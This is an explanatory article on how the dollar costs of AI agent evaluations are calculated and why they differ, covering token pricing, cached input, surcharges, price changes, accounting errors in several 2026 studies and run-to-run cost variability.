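# The cost of AI agent evaluations: why dollar figures differ and how early stopping distorts comparisons

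## What does the dollar figure of an agent evaluation count?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and picks its next action, until it submits an answer or something stops it. Evaluators test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a way to decide whether the agent solved it. They usually report a score, the share of tasks solved. Increasingly, they also report a dollar cost, because agents with nearly the same score can differ several-fold in what they cost to run. To interpret that cost, readers need to know how providers bill for their models and which charges the evaluator included.

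An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) defines as the prompts, tools and control logic that let the model work as an agent. The scaffold affects cost because it determines what text the model receives at each step. The same model in two scaffolds is therefore two different agents, whose scores and costs can differ.

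Providers charge for their models by the token, a chunk of text that is on average a bit shorter than an English word. They quote prices per million tokens and charge more for output (what the model writes) than for input (what it reads). In September 2025, according to Kapoor and colleagues' price list, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. Newer models have surpassed all three, but their costs are calculated the same way.

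### From tokens to dollars

The basic formula is a sum over the types of token:

cost of a run = Σ (millions of tokens of type *i* × price per million for type *i*)

A run here is one attempt by one agent at one task. The token types usually include fresh input, cached input (text the provider has already processed and bills at a reduced rate when it is sent again) and output. Some providers also charge separately for writing text into the cache. Output normally includes the reasoning tokens the model generates while thinking, even if the provider hides them.

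*Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), which compares agents with single model calls on tasks about software repositories, reports token counts that can be used in the formula. One agent running on Anthropic's Sonnet model used an average of 10,700 fresh input tokens, 18,200 tokens read from the cache, 4,900 written to it, and 720 output tokens. At assumed prices of $3, $0.30, $3.75 and $15 per million tokens, respectively, the four parts come to about 3.2, 0.5, 1.8 and 1.1 cents, or 6.7 cents for the run. Output accounts for about 2% of the tokens and 16% of the bill, and the rest of the money goes to input.

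A single model call on the same tasks took in only 5,000 to 8,000 tokens, so the agent read at least four times as much. But the Sonnet agent was cheaper when a single call needed more than about 30,000 tokens of prepared material, presumably because an agent can fetch only the parts it needs. These were short jobs, finished in under half a minute. Agents read far more on longer jobs because of the way they work.

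### Why long runs are expensive

A model called through an ordinary API (the interface through which software calls it) has no memory of previous steps. *Beyond Context Limits* (2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which the client keeps a list of messages, appends the newest one, and sends the entire list again. The provider's servers can avoid reprocessing the old part, but commercial providers typically still charge something for it each time the client sends it.

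Say that each step adds *k* tokens to the history, counting both what the model wrote and what the tool returned, and that the opening prompt is also about *k* tokens long. The first step sends *k* tokens, the second 2*k*, the third 3*k*, and the *n*th sends *nk*. The total is

*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *k* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2

With *k* = 2,000, a run of 50 steps sends 2.55 million input tokens, though the history at the end is only 100,000 tokens long. A run of 100 steps sends 10.1 million, nearly four times as many. At GPT-5's price above, without a discount for cached text, the input costs $3.19 for the shorter run and $12.63 for the longer one. At Claude Opus 4.1's price, it costs about $38 and $152. Output costs far less. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens at each step, 50 steps produce 25,000 output tokens, which cost 25 cents at GPT-5's price.

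Most of the spending also comes late in the run. Steps 51 to 100 account for three quarters of the longer run's input, so an agent that repeats itself without progress in the second half does so when steps cost the most.

Opening prompts are often long because they have to describe every tool. If the opening prompt has *P* tokens instead of *k*, the total becomes *nP* + *k* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2. A 10,000-token opening prompt in the 50-step example brings the input to 2.95 million tokens. The *nP* term grows only in proportion to the number of steps, so it makes up a larger share of the total in short runs.

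How closely an agent follows the formula depends on what its scaffold keeps. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) points out that reasoning hidden by the API adds to the cost of the step that produced it but doesn't necessarily lengthen later prompts, whereas reasoning traces and wordy intermediate output that a scaffold retains are billed again at every later step. Some scaffolds don't replay the history. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), the single-agent baseline receives the full conversation each turn, and its prompt total grows quadratically. The coordinating model in the multi-agent system instead gets a fresh two-message prompt with a compact record of the actions so far.

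In theory, an agent that doesn't re-send its full history can use far fewer input tokens. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) calculates that, with 500 new tokens per turn, re-sending everything uses roughly 6 times as many input tokens over 100 turns as holding each prompt to 4,000 tokens, and roughly 13 times as many over 200. Measured savings can be smaller. In *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026), which had agents carry out sequences of experiments, one task used 1.25 million tokens when the agent re-sent its history and 627,000, about half as many, when it did not. The paper also reports a fourfold ratio at 100 iterations, but that figure is an extrapolation. These token counts don't show whether an agent with a trimmed history still solves as many tasks.

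The cost of running the same model on the same benchmark can vary widely, even when prices stay the same. The evaluator then publishes a total or average cost for these runs.

### Per task, per pass, per study

DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 tasks. One reader of its results mistook the price of a single task for the price of the whole benchmark, and so underestimated the total by a factor of 113. If each task cost $4, for example, the whole benchmark would cost $452.

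The mistake is easy to make because the vocabulary is a mess. At least four quantities go by the name of "the cost of the evaluation":

- the cost of one run, meaning one attempt at one task;
- the cost of one pass, meaning one attempt at every task in the benchmark;
- the cost of several passes, which evaluators make because agents don't behave identically each time;
- the cost of a whole study, with many agents and perhaps many benchmarks.

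Many sources say "run" for a pass. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article published on the AI platform Hugging Face, cites one project that spent $46,000 on 242 "agent runs". These are passes, at about $190 each on average, and a reader who took them for single attempts would greatly overestimate the cost of an attempt. The article's summary table has a column for what "one evaluation" means, but its entries still use different units. The entry for ResearchGym, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, covers three attempts at each task, while the entry for MLE-bench, which uses data-science competitions, covers one.

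Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) shows all the units at once. The team set out to test agents under uniform conditions while varying the model, the scaffold and the benchmark. They used nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. Most of the scaffolds came from earlier work on each benchmark, and the team added a general-purpose scaffold that it tried on three benchmarks. Their software starts each task in its own isolated environment, spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines, logs every model call, and converts the logged tokens to dollars at September 24, 2025 prices.

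The study's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. The paper also uses "runs" for passes, each a combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. The team ran 186 of these, and the paper analyzes 142. The average pass cost about $215 if the $40,000 covers all 186, or $282 if it covers only the 142, but the paper doesn't make clear which.

The average leaves out most of what someone setting a budget would want to know, because costs vary widely between benchmarks and even more between individual agents. Averaged over models, a pass cost $13 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, where agents operate live websites. The table uses the ranges that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* took from the live leaderboard in April 2026, for four benchmarks whose task counts it also reports. The last column is the cost of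 the most expensive pass divided by the number of tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cheapest pass | Dearest pass | Dearest pass, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | $0.19 | $77 | $0.75 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $2 | $510 | $11.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | $4 | $1,600 | $32.00 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $5 | $1,610 | $5.37 |

The last two rows have almost the same top price for a pass, but per task, the coding benchmark (SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of real software issues) is six times as expensive as the web one. Someone deciding whether to run the benchmark needs the price of a pass, while someone who wants to know what it costs to have an agent fix a bug needs the price per task.

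HAL is no longer large by the standards of the field. METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do, used roughly $400,000 in API credits over six days in 2026, according to its post of October 14. That is close to $67,000 a day, and the total is ten times HAL's. Unlike HAL's total, however, METR's figure is an organization's spending over a period, and it can't be converted into a price per task without knowing how many runs it covered.

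A published cost can differ from what the researchers spent, because it may include donated API credits. OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues credits for evaluating its models, so part of HAL's $40,000 is the value of tokens at the provider's prices, not money they paid. Counting credits this way is better for comparing agents, since a donation to the evaluator doesn't make a model cheaper for anyone else.

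### What the figure may leave out

The token formula covers only the agent's own model calls. An evaluation also uses other resources, and evaluators differ in how many of these they include in the dollar figure.

Grading is the cost readers are least likely to think of. When a task has no simple right answer, evaluators often have a second model judge the work, and they pay for that model by the token too. In PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, an agent tries to replicate twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, and the judge checks the results against 8,316 criteria. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the agent's API cost with OpenAI's o1 model at about $400 a paper, or $8,000 for all twenty. Grading with the smaller o3-mini adds $66 a paper, or $1,320. Grading with o1 would have cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600, which is twice the agent's cost. If an evaluator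 reported only the combined cost, switching the judge from o3-mini to o1 would raise it from $9,320 to $24,600, even though the agent's cost stayed the same.

HAL's costs come from logged model calls and exclude the virtual machines. This is probably a small omission for a customer-service benchmark, but computing can be half the bill on benchmarks where agents train their own models. One pass through MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) for each of 75 competitions, or 1,800 GPU-hours. At the article's assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that is $2,700 out of a total of roughly $5,500 with o1-preview as the model, so a cost column that counted only tokens would show about half the total.

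Some runs cost money but produce nothing usable. A browser crashes, or the provider temporarily refuses requests because the evaluator has sent too many. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents fail silently when they hit such a rate limit, and the evaluation software then marks the answer wrong. The evaluator still pays for the tokens used before the failure, and pays again to rerun the task. It is usually unclear whether the published figure includes the abandoned attempt. The HAL team had to discard a whole set of runs, after spending $1,000 to test agents on an airline customer-service benchmark, because the scaffold from the benchmark's official repository contained examples from the test itself.

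Repeating an evaluation multiplies its cost. Most of HAL's results come from a single pass because the team couldn't afford enough passes to calculate margins of error. By the article's estimate, running eight passes for every combination would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. A report can give the average score from several passes alongside the cost of one pass, as long as the reader is told.

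The dollar figure almost never includes staff time. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before their software existed, and that a bug in the logging library they relied on took months to resolve. A week of an engineer's salary would exceed the API bill for most passes in the table above.

Errors can also make the figure too high. SWE-Agent, one of HAL's coding scaffolds, saves money by using cached input, which is billed at a discount, but HAL's team calculated the cost of every token at full price. SWE-Agent's reported costs are therefore too high, by an amount that depends on how much of the input came from the cache.

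### Three uses for a cost figure

Whether an omission matters depends on what someone wants the figure for.

A person budgeting for an evaluation needs to estimate its total cost in advance, so every item above counts, including the crashed runs and the judge. Kapoor and colleagues never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else they did. They were also constrained by Anthropic's default spending limit, which price lists don't show. The limit was $5,000 a month even for customers in the highest tier, and larger evaluations needed special approval.

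A company choosing an agent to deploy can ignore what the evaluator spent on grading, because it won't run the benchmark's judge in deployment. It does need to count failed attempts, since it will pay for those too. On ScienceAgentBench, for example, HAL found that OpenAI's o4-mini solved 27% of the tasks, while GPT-5 solved 30% at about five times the cost. Whether the extra three percentage points are worth the money depends on what happens when the agent fails. As Kapoor and colleagues note, a web benchmark gives the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details, and token counts don't distinguish between these failures either.

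A measure of capability per dollar shows how much ability a given sum buys, and perhaps how fast that is changing. It should include everything the agent spent but exclude the evaluator's crashed virtual machines and discarded passes, which reflect on the evaluator and not on the agent. It should also state the date of the prices used. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release, so the same runs, with the same token counts, cost a fifth as much at the new price.

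## How do prices and billing rules change the bill for identical work?

The number of tokens in an agent's log is fixed once the run ends, but their cost still depends on which of the provider's rates the evaluator applies, and on what day. The 50-step run from the previous section, for example, sent 2.55 million input tokens, only 100,000 of them new. If the model wrote 300 tokens at each step, it produced 15,000 output tokens in all.

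At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, with no discount for repeated text, the run costs

2.55 × $5 + 0.015 × $25 = $12.75 + $0.375 ≈ $13.13

Nearly all of that pays for text the provider has already processed. If the provider bills that text at a cached rate of $0.50 per million, the run costs

0.1 × $5 + 2.45 × $0.50 + 0.015 × $25 = $0.50 + $1.225 + $0.375 = $2.10

That is less than a sixth of the first bill, for exactly the same work.

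### Cached input and output

The $2.10 leaves out the charge for putting text into the cache. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input rate to store text for five minutes and twice the input rate to store it for an hour, which adds 12.5 cents or 50 cents in the example. Letting the cache expire can cost more. If a slow test suite delays the agent's last step by more than five minutes, the provider has to process and store 98,000 old tokens again, for 61 cents instead of 5.

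The discount also depends on the scaffold. It applies only to the start of the prompt, up to the first change from an earlier request. If a scaffold rewrites its early history, the provider charges the full rate for everything after the change. Trimming the history therefore saves less money than you would expect from the token counts, and may save none.

The discount varies by model. A cached token used to cost a tenth of a fresh one on most major models, and on many it still does. But Anthropic charges a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI charges a twentieth for GPT-6.1 Sol. At a fortieth, the example run would cost $1.18. Evaluation software that assumes a tenth for every model will overstate the cost of these three models.

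Output tokens get no such discount, and they include the model's reasoning. Another 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens at each step in the example would add 50,000 output tokens, or $1.25. That is 10% of the bill without caching and 60% with it.

Caching can therefore change which of two agents is cheaper, so an evaluator who ignores it may recommend the more expensive agent to people who use caching. For example, a second agent might take only 20 steps but reason at length, producing 100,000 output tokens. If its scaffold doesn't put the reasoning back into later prompts, it sends 420,000 input tokens, of which 40,000 are new. At full rates it costs $4.60, about a third as much as the 50-step agent. With caching it costs $2.89, 38% more than the 50-step agent does.

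### Discounts, surcharges and resellers

Providers also charge different prices for the same tokens depending on the level of service. Anthropic charges half price for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and waits for the results, and the discount combines with caching. Batch processing suits agents badly because an agent needs each reply before it can choose its next action, so a 50-step run would need 50 batches in a row. Grading is a much better use, since a judge model can often assess finished work in a single call.

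Providers charge more for faster processing and for control over where it happens or where data is kept. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes a Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in that family, that runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price. Anthropic adds 10% for processing only in the United States, and OpenAI adds 10% for keeping data in a chosen region.

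Long prompts can trigger a surcharge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* bills a request with more than 272,000 input tokens at twice the usual input rate and 1.5 times the usual output rate, and the higher rates apply to the whole request. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the prompt, an agent passes that threshold at step 137. With no caching and an input price of $4 per million tokens, the input for step 136 costs $1.09 and the input for step 137 costs $2.19. Over a run of 200 steps, the surcharge raises the input bill by 54%. Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, with a threshold of 200,000 tokens. A cost calculator that uses one input price and one output price will leave out the surcharge, so its estimates will be too low, but only for the longest runs.

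Many evaluators buy access through a reseller such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to whichever company is hosting the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that such services could by default serve different quantizations of a model under one name. Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run and can change its answers. They also found that some providers swap the model behind a name without notice. A lower price from a reseller may therefore be for a slightly different model, and so not for identical work.

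### When the same text becomes more tokens

The price of a page of text depends on both the price per token and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Companies use different tokenizers, and sometimes a company changes its own. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 that may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. The company links it to better performance on a wide range of tasks.

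The list price doesn't reveal the change. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a price list for coding agents in which Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 both cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, though Opus 5 came after the change. If all the text in the example run took 35% more tokens, the bill with caching would rise from $2.10 to $2.84 at the same prices. The 35% is an upper limit, and the actual increase depends on an agent's mix of code, prose and tool output, so an evaluator has to measure it.

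### How three papers from 2026 priced their tokens

Liang and colleagues study a small model that watches coding agents and stops runs likely to fail. They charge every input token at the full rate, cached or not, using prices fixed as of September 18, 2026. They call the result a standardized comparison and don't present it as an estimate of anyone's actual bill. An advantage of this method is that the figures don't depend on whether a cache expired.

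Pricing without cache discounts also makes long runs look expensive. Liang and colleagues price the small monitor by its GPU time, so caching would lower the cost of the agent's work but not the cost of monitoring it. In one of their settings, monitoring lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. By their own calculation, this saving would disappear if monitoring cost about 3.8 times as much. It would also disappear if the agent's costs fell to about a quarter, and caching can cut a bill by that much, so the saving may not hold at cached rates. Their larger savings on a harder benchmark hold even if monitoring costs ten times as much.

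Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2026), in *TraceBench*, tested whether agents can work out which property of a simulated physical system changed partway through a recording. They apply a separate cached rate:

cost = [(prompt tokens − cached tokens) × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price] / 1,000,000

The formula leaves out the surcharge for writing to the cache, so it slightly understates costs for models that have one. This doesn't change the paper's main cost result. Claude Opus 4.6 cost an average of $5.20 to $8.60 per run, depending on the test condition, compared with $1.30 to $1.80 for GPT-5.5, and adding Claude's surcharge would widen the gap.

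Pan, Panzeri and colleagues (2026) left a cache-writing surcharge out of the cost of one configuration in *BIABench*, which had agents analyze microscope images from published biology studies. They calculate that the surcharge came to at most 25 cents per run on average, on a cost of $4.53.

A bigger problem is that their dollar figures come from two sources. For the configurations that use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and for one other configuration, the researchers added up what the provider billed. For the rest, they multiplied logged tokens by list prices. They used billed amounts for Claude Code because it spreads a run over several sessions, and its own token counts miss some of them.

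The list prices they used for GPT-5.6 Sol are also half of what OpenAI charged. Per million tokens, they used $2 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output, without explaining why. OpenAI lists $4, $0.40 and $20. The lower prices match what OpenAI charges for a later model, GPT-6 Sol. Because all three rates are exactly half, switching to OpenAI's prices doubles every estimate but doesn't change the billed figure. The table applies OpenAI's prices to the six agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

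| Agent | Source of the cost | Published cost per run | At OpenAI's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Provider's bill | $4.75 | $4.75 |
| Agentic-J | Tokens × price | $3.01 | $6.02 |
| Codex | Tokens × price | $0.87 | $1.74 |
| DeepSeek Harness | Tokens × price | $0.67 | $1.34 |
| Biomni | Tokens × price | $0.51 | $1.02 |
| CopilotJ | Tokens × price | $0.38 | $0.76 |

Agentic-J goes from cheaper than Claude Code to more expensive. The ratio of Claude Code's cost to that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, drops from 5.5 to 2.7.

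The data don't show how much of the smaller gap comes from the agent and how much from the accounting. The median Claude Code run logged 994,000 input tokens, less than half as many as Codex. At OpenAI's prices, without caching, those tokens and the output would cost about $4.19, still below the $4.75 bill. The comparison is rough because it sets a median token count against an average cost, but it suggests that the log is missing tokens, as the researchers warn.

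### Why published figures go stale

HAL calculates costs using prices from a single day in September 2025, which keeps its agents comparable with each other, but its figures become outdated as prices change. Kapoor and colleagues warn that prices change "frequently and often dramatically", and cite the o3 price cut as an example.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), however, collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found only one case of a company changing the price of its own existing model. Prices fell mostly because new models replaced old ones. When several companies hosted the same model, its price could rise if the cheapest host stopped offering it.

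In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the prices of all three existing GPT-5.6 models. It lowered the prices of the mid-range Terra and the small Luna on July 30. According to a post on the company's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a promotional cut for Sol followed on August 21. The post also lists the old and new rates. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to the 50-step run, with caching but without the charge for cache writes.

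| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Example run before | Example run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 → $4.00 | $30.00 → $20.00 | $2.18 | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 → $2.00 | $15.00 → $12.00 | $1.09 | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 → $0.20 | $6.00 → $1.20 | $0.44 | $0.09 |

Luna's price fell by a factor of five between June and August, so a cost column that mixed results from those months would show the August runs costing a fifth as much for identical work. Liang and colleagues' 425 Luna runs on one benchmark cost $28.44 at the September price and would have cost $142 in early July. Sol's price cut was less even, at 20% for input and 33% for output, so agents that mostly read save less than agents that write a lot.

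OpenAI attributes the July price cuts to more efficient models and servers. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to competition, including from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Both explanations may be right, but neither relates to how well an agent performed in an evaluation.

Evaluators may also disagree about whether Sol's new price is a list price. OpenAI calls it promotional and guaranteed it only through November 21, 2026. Liang and colleagues include it in their list-price schedule, but Anthropic states on its rate card that a promotional price is not a list price. Two careful evaluators could therefore report "list prices" for the same model on the same day that differ by 20% or more.

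By then OpenAI also sold newer models. It charges $10, $2 and $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, respectively. At those rates, the example log would cost $4.20, $0.84 and $0.04, although each model would really have produced its own log.

### Cheaper for the same score, dearer at the top

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know how fast the cost of reaching a given score has fallen. They combined their archived prices with scores and token counts from the research group Epoch AI for three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems, and the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. For each benchmark they fitted the equation

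log(cost of a pass) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · time + error

The logit of a score *s*, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so a given change in score counts for more there. When time is measured in years, the cost of reaching a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main analysis includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

The cost of reaching a fixed score fell about 5-fold a year on the science questions and 12-fold on the mathematics. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is also about 5-fold, but it rests on 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, where a value below 1 would mean that costs rose. SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the three that tests agents, so the evidence for falling costs is weakest for agent evaluations.

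Gundlach and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate that token prices, at a fixed level of performance, were falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. They give several reasons for the difference, including that Epoch studied an earlier period and fewer models. The most relevant reason here is that Epoch tracked the price of a token, while Gundlach and colleagues tracked the price of running a whole benchmark. Newer models, especially those that reason at length, use more tokens, which offsets part of the fall in token prices.

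For the top-scoring models, growth in computation more than cancels the fall in token prices. The cost of running the best-scoring model of the day rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. The exact rates are unreliable because each benchmark's trend rests on only about five to seven models. The upward direction is easier to believe because the mechanism is simple. In the paper's example, if tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the record score costs 10 times as much as before.

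Higher spending also accounts for part of the progress in scores. On the science questions, scores rose about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of the benchmark constant. So the same score would probably cost less now than an old dollar figure suggests, but testing the newest models will cost more.

### Dollars or tokens?

Since prices change for reasons unrelated to the agents, evaluators might prefer to report tokens. HAL reported both tokens and dollars. For each benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues drew a Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on both cost and score. (An agent also had to beat any mixture that uses one agent for some tasks and another for the rest.) Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when they measured cost in tokens, but only one when they measured it in dollars. That benchmark tests whether agents can reproduce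 the computations in scientific papers.

The difference comes from the price. In September 2025, Opus 4.1 cost 12 times as much as GPT-5 per input token and 7.5 times as much per output token. It sometimes used tokens efficiently, but rarely enough to offset its higher price. Someone choosing an agent that month needed the dollar result, while someone studying model efficiency might prefer the token result because price cuts don't change it. Opus prices did fall between generations, and Claude Opus 4.6 costs a third as much per token as Opus 4.1.

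But token totals have serious faults too. They count every token of every model equally, although an output token in the opening example costs 50 times as much as a cached one. The 20-step agent that reasoned at length used a fifth as many tokens as the 50-step agent but still cost more with caching. Differences between tokenizers distort the totals further, and so do differences in model size, because a large model needs more computation per token than a small one. The counts can also be wrong. For three Codex runs, Pan and colleagues had to estimate tokens from the number of characters.

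Dollars are the better unit for making a decision if the evaluator applies the same rules to every agent and dates the prices. Token counts are a better record because anyone can use them to recalculate the cost when prices change, provided that fresh input, cached input, cache writes and output are listed separately. A dollar total can't be converted back into tokens, so a reader without the counts can correct it only in special cases, such as the exact halving in Pan and colleagues' price list.

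## Why does the same agent cost different amounts from run to run?

The same agent usually costs a different amount each time it runs the same task, even if prices stay the same. Models normally choose words partly at random, so an agent may open a different file at its third step and follow a different path for the rest of the run.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured how much costs vary from run to run. They ran eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, in OpenHands, a scaffold for coding agents that re-sends the full history at every step. Each model attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified four times, for a total of 16,000 runs.

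On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs at a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The paper also reports that runs on the same task differed in cost by up to 30 times. Both can be true because the first figure is an average over 4,000 groups of four runs, and a single 30-fold gap would raise that average by less than 0.01. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 30-fold gap is between runs of the same model or of different models. A gap that large would be less surprising between different models.

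If it is one model, some tasks must be much less predictable than others. If the costs of every task followed the same bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an average ratio of 2 would imply that the largest of the 4,000 ratios was only about 6 or 7.

The ratio also tends to rise with the number of runs, since more runs give more chances of an extreme one. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents on cleaner and messier versions of the same code, with ten runs for each task and version. The most expensive of the ten typically used about 2.5 times as many input tokens as the cheapest, and the ratio was above 2 in 72% of the groups of ten. Under the bell-curve assumption, a twofold ratio over four runs corresponds to about 2.7 over ten, so the two studies found similar variability.

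### How small differences grow

An agent's cost grows faster than its number of steps, because each step re-sends the history. By the formula for re-sent history, going from 50 steps to 70 raises the input from 2.55 million tokens to 4.97 million, which is 95% more input for 40% more steps. With caching, the bill rises somewhat less, by 73%, from $2.10 to $3.64 at the $5, $0.50 and $25 rates used earlier.

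It also matters when the agent takes in new text. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, built a tool that forecasts an agent's token use, and it relies on a simple identity. If one stretch of a run makes the prompt *g* tokens longer and *n* more model calls follow, those calls include an extra

*n* × *g*

input tokens. Reading a 20,000-token file at step 10 of a 50-step run therefore adds 800,000 input tokens over the remaining 40 steps. Reading the same file at step 45 adds 100,000.

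Giving an agent less text to read can raise the total cost if the agent then takes more steps. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a review of research on token spending, describes an experiment that removed 38% of the tokens in tool output. The bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

### Differences between tasks

Cost varies more between tasks than between repeats of the same task. In Bai and colleagues' data, averaged over models and repeats, the most expensive task used about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest. At Anthropic's October 2025 prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 million input tokens cost $2.10 if all were cached and $21 if none were.

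Experts' ratings of task difficulty may help to plan a whole benchmark, but they predict the cost of any single task poorly. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each task, and Bai and colleagues compared these with the tokens used. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.32, where 1 means that they agree on every pair of tasks and 0 means that they disagree as often as they agree. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour, and 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

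Bai and colleagues also report that expensive tasks vary more between repeats. Their evidence for this is weaker, because the standard deviation they plot for each task combines four repeats from each of eight models. A task on which the models differ a lot would have a high standard deviation even if each model used the same number of tokens every time.

### What the extra spending buys

Tasks that used more tokens had lower success rates, perhaps because they were harder. To hold difficulty constant, Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs of the same task from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then leveled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, accuracy fell at the higher ranks.

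Agents in the expensive runs more often viewed or edited the same file again. This suggests that some of the money went to repeating work, although the researchers note that not every expensive run fits the pattern. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* also lists retry loops and work that continues after the agent already has a passing solution as sources of extra cost.

The data show that a high cost is no sign of a good answer. They don't show that giving an agent a larger budget is useless, because nobody set how much each run spent. An agent that misreads a bug early will both spend more and fail more often, so the expensive runs include many that failed for reasons other than the amount spent.

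Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern using time instead of tokens. In BIABench, each agent attempted each task three times. The longest run scored highest in 20 of the 70 combinations of agent and task where the scores clearly differed, slightly fewer than the 23 expected by chance. Across all tasks, runs that scored below 0.1 took a median of 21 minutes, while those that scored at least 0.5 took 10. But within a task, time and score were essentially uncorrelated, so much of that gap probably comes from hard tasks that are slow and rarely solved.

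### Which tokens make up the bill

Bai and colleagues broke down the costs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by token type. They divided each run into five phases: setup, exploring the code, fixing it, validating the fix and closing out. Cached input was the largest category in every phase, in both tokens and dollars.

In one run traced step by step, the cost of cached input rose slowly and steadily as the history grew. Spikes in cost came from steps that added something new, such as opening a file, running tests, writing a script or summarizing the result. Cached input accounts for most of the bill, and its cost depends on how much the agent has added and how many steps it takes afterwards.

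The paper's claim that an output token costs roughly 80 times as much as a cached one is wrong for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's price list, which the paper cites, gives $15 per million output tokens and $0.30 per million cached tokens, a ratio of 50. The 80 fits GPT-5, which OpenAI's *GPT-5* page lists at $10 and $0.125. The error doesn't undermine the finding about cached input, which is easier to explain with the correct ratio. Cached input costs more than output once there are more than 50 cached tokens for each output token, and long runs easily exceed that, with 163 in the 50-step example.

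The paper's cost formula for GPT-5 contains a second error. It prices cached input at 20% of the normal rate, but the price list beside it gives 10%. If the researchers used the formula as printed, their dollar figures for GPT-5 are too high, though their token counts are unaffected.

Cached input may no longer be the largest cost on newer models. Anthropic's *Pricing* page for Claude Fable 5.2 lists $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input, so an output token costs 200 times as much as a cached one. If we ignore the charge for cache writes, cached input makes up 58% of the bill for the same 50-step run at Sonnet 4.5's prices, but only 26% at Fable 5.2's prices, less than either new input or output.

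### Can an agent predict its own bill?

If difficulty ratings don't help much, the agent might be able to estimate the cost itself before it starts. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code and run existing tests, but told it to finish with a token estimate instead of a fix. Each model made three predictions per task.

The highest correlation between predicted and actual tokens was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output, which means a straight-line fit to those predictions accounts for about 15% of the variance. Every model's predictions tended to be too low, especially for input, where the estimates stayed small even when actual totals reached the millions.

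The prompt contained a worked example with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have anchored the guesses. The researchers therefore repeated the test without the example, on the two models that still followed the instructions. Those models underestimated even more, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also spent more than twice as much on predicting the cost of a task as on doing it, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% of the task's cost on its prediction.

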